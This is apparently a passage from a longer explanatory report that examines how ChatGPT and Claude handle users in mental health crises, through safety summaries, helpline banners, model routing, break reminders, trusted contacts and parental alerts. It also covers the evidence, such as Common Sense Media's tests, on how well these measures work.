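OpenAI found that, in ordinary chats, replies with and without the summaries were broadly comparable in quality, and users had no meaningful preference between them. This suggests that the feature doesn't make ChatGPT noticeably more cautious with users in general. It is weaker evidence about the small number of people whose summaries are mistaken or out of date.

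According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra improved significantly on conversations with hidden signs of self-harm or violence, both with and without safety context from other chats. The model therefore seems better at recognising danger even without that context.

### Privacy and mistaken flags

Users can't avoid this safeguard by turning off memory. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that safety features may still use limited information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. This applies even to temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history. OpenAI can also store these chats for up to 30 days for safety reasons.

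It makes sense not to let users switch the feature off, because someone hiding a plan might do that first. But people may also choose a temporary chat to talk about something they have never told anyone. If they learn that ChatGPT might remember it, some could decide to say nothing. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

A mistaken note could affect many later conversations. For example, a note about the man who asked why his brother had died by suicide might record that he asked about suicide but leave out his brother. ChatGPT might then become guarded when he later wanted help with a farewell speech for a colleague, and he wouldn't know why. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor its help page on temporary chats mentions a way to read or correct the notes.

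Deciding how long to keep records of warning signs is also difficult. Past self-harm is one of the strongest predictors of suicide, so a warning sign can stay relevant for years. But someone who has recovered may not want a chatbot to keep treating them as a patient.

### Helpline banners

Safety summaries change the information available to the model, while other safeguards, such as the crisis banner on Claude.ai, operate outside it. Through the banner, users can chat with a trained professional, call a helpline or find local services. Anthropic gets the banner's resources from ThroughLine, an organisation that maintains a verified network of helplines and services in more than 170 countries.

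Such banners can protect people even when the model's reply is poor, and they inconvenience users little if the classifier triggers them by mistake. Anthropic's account of the banner doesn't include how many at-risk users the classifier misses or how many users follow the links.

*Beyond Simulations* (2026) shows how a company could measure part of this. The study used real conversations with a mental health chatbot that users had agreed to share for research. Clinicians confirmed which sessions involved suicidal thoughts or non-suicidal self-injury. The main measure, the end-to-end failure rate, was the share of those sessions in which neither the banner nor the model gave crisis resources. This is more informative than testing the classifier alone, because the model may mention a helpline when the classifier misses the danger.

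Clinicians also reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations to look for cases that the automated systems had missed. When reviewers find no failures in a random sample of *n* conversations, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 0.5% for 600 conversations.

The same review would be much less useful for ChatGPT. If about 0.15% of conversations contained explicit signs of suicidal planning, a sample of 600 would include roughly one. To show that failures occur in fewer than one conversation in 100,000, clinicians would have to read 300,000 conversations without finding a failure.

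Even a perfect end-to-end score would only mean that users saw crisis resources, not that they used them or that the rest of the reply was safe.

### Switching models and suggesting breaks

ChatGPT can also switch a sensitive conversation to a different model, which drew complaints from users attached to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) explains that its router had been sending conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models. The company then decided to send these conversations to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model.

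OpenAI said it made the change to provide helpful replies more quickly. The change was probably also safer for people with delusions, given the two models' mental health scores. But switching works well only if OpenAI knows which model best handles each kind of distress, and the best model can change with each release. OpenAI hasn't reported how often the router misses people in danger or switches people who are fine.

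Reminders to take a break grew out of early 2025 research on heavy ChatGPT users. Safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to pause, according to MIT Media Lab's copy of an article on OpenAI's response to users who lost touch with reality. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea made no progress for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users.

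ChatGPT now shows reminders to take a break during long sessions, and OpenAI has made them more frequent for teenagers. They might help someone who has lost track of time, but a person with mania who feels no need for sleep could easily dismiss them. A fixed timer also can't distinguish that person from a student revising for an exam. OpenAI hasn't published evidence that the reminders shorten sessions or reduce emotional reliance.

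### Trusted contacts

ChatGPT can involve another person if an adult user has arranged it in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the process:

1. The user names one adult, who must accept the invitation within a week.
2. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact and suggests ways to start the conversation.
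3. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message saying why OpenAI is worried and encouraging them to check in. It doesn't include any of the conversation.

OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* adds that conversations go to the reviewers only after the user has received the warning. This is fair to users, but someone who doesn't want to be stopped will also know that a message may be sent.

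Human review is sensible here because a false alarm does more harm than an unnecessary banner. It could frighten the contact, embarrass the user and make them less willing to confide in ChatGPT again. But review delays the alert, and an hour can be too long for someone who intends to act now. OpenAI says the feature isn't an emergency service.

The feature is also least available to the people who most need company, because they may have nobody to name as a trusted contact. Someone who has a trusted contact could benefit a great deal, especially if setting up the feature leads the two of them to talk about what would help. OpenAI's announcement cites expert guidance that social connection protects against suicide, but it gives no results for the feature.

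### Alerts to parents

Parents whose accounts are linked to a teenager's can receive alerts about suicide, self-harm and, since August 2026, eating disorders. In February, OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families" with its parental controls but gave no figures. Common Sense Media has tested whether the alerts arrive.

Its testers created more than a dozen new accounts for teenagers in crisis and linked each one to a parent's account. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all included explicit disclosures about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent account received an alert.

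The testers did receive four alerts during broader tests that ran for weeks. Before ChatGPT for Teens launched, they sent 990 prompts from one 13-year-old's account, and psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of them called for crisis resources. Two alerts arrived, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. After the launch, the testers sent 450 prompts from a similar account, of which 251 called for crisis resources. Two alerts arrived, both within an hour of testing on the topics concerned. None of the alerts after the launch showed when the conversation had taken place.

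Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on a history of worrying conversations rather than on how serious a single disclosure is. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and it has since added this to its help page. Some of the test accounts had been linked for longer than that, so this delay doesn't explain every missing alert.

The explanation about account history is plausible but unproven. The new accounts were free, while the one that produced the later alerts was paid, and they also differed in age and number of messages sent. A fairer test would compare otherwise identical accounts with and without earlier worrying chats. It would also include teenagers' ordinary conversations to measure false alerts, because Common Sense Media measured only missed ones. Even so, a parent who links accounts after a frightening evening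 would reasonably expect the alerts to work that night.

Teenagers who register as adults may not get this protection. When testers registered as adults, ChatGPT kept them in the adult version over many days, even after they said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

### What happens to users afterwards

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published figures on what happens to people after a crisis conversation. The randomized trials on chatbots and loneliness provide little evidence about people in immediate danger. Lawsuits describe some of the worst outcomes in detail, but they don't show how common those outcomes are or what would have happened without the chatbot. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who turned to AI during a mental health crisis, notes that it remains unclear how common such harm is overall or what causes it.

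The companies should be able to collect some of the missing information, such as how many people open a helpline link, how many have a trusted contact, how many alerts go out and how often reviewers reject a flag. It would be harder to learn whether a trusted contact reached the user in time, because that happens outside the app and people would have to agree to a follow-up.

It is even harder to find out whether safer replies reduce suicide attempts or deaths, and a 65% fall in undesired replies can't be used to estimate lives saved. Companies can't see most attempts or deaths, and people who disclose suicidal thoughts to a chatbot may differ from those who don't.

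The annual reports that California will require from July 2027 should at least show how many crisis referrals companion chatbots make. A rise in that number could mean that more users are in distress, that detection has improved, or that there are more false alarms.
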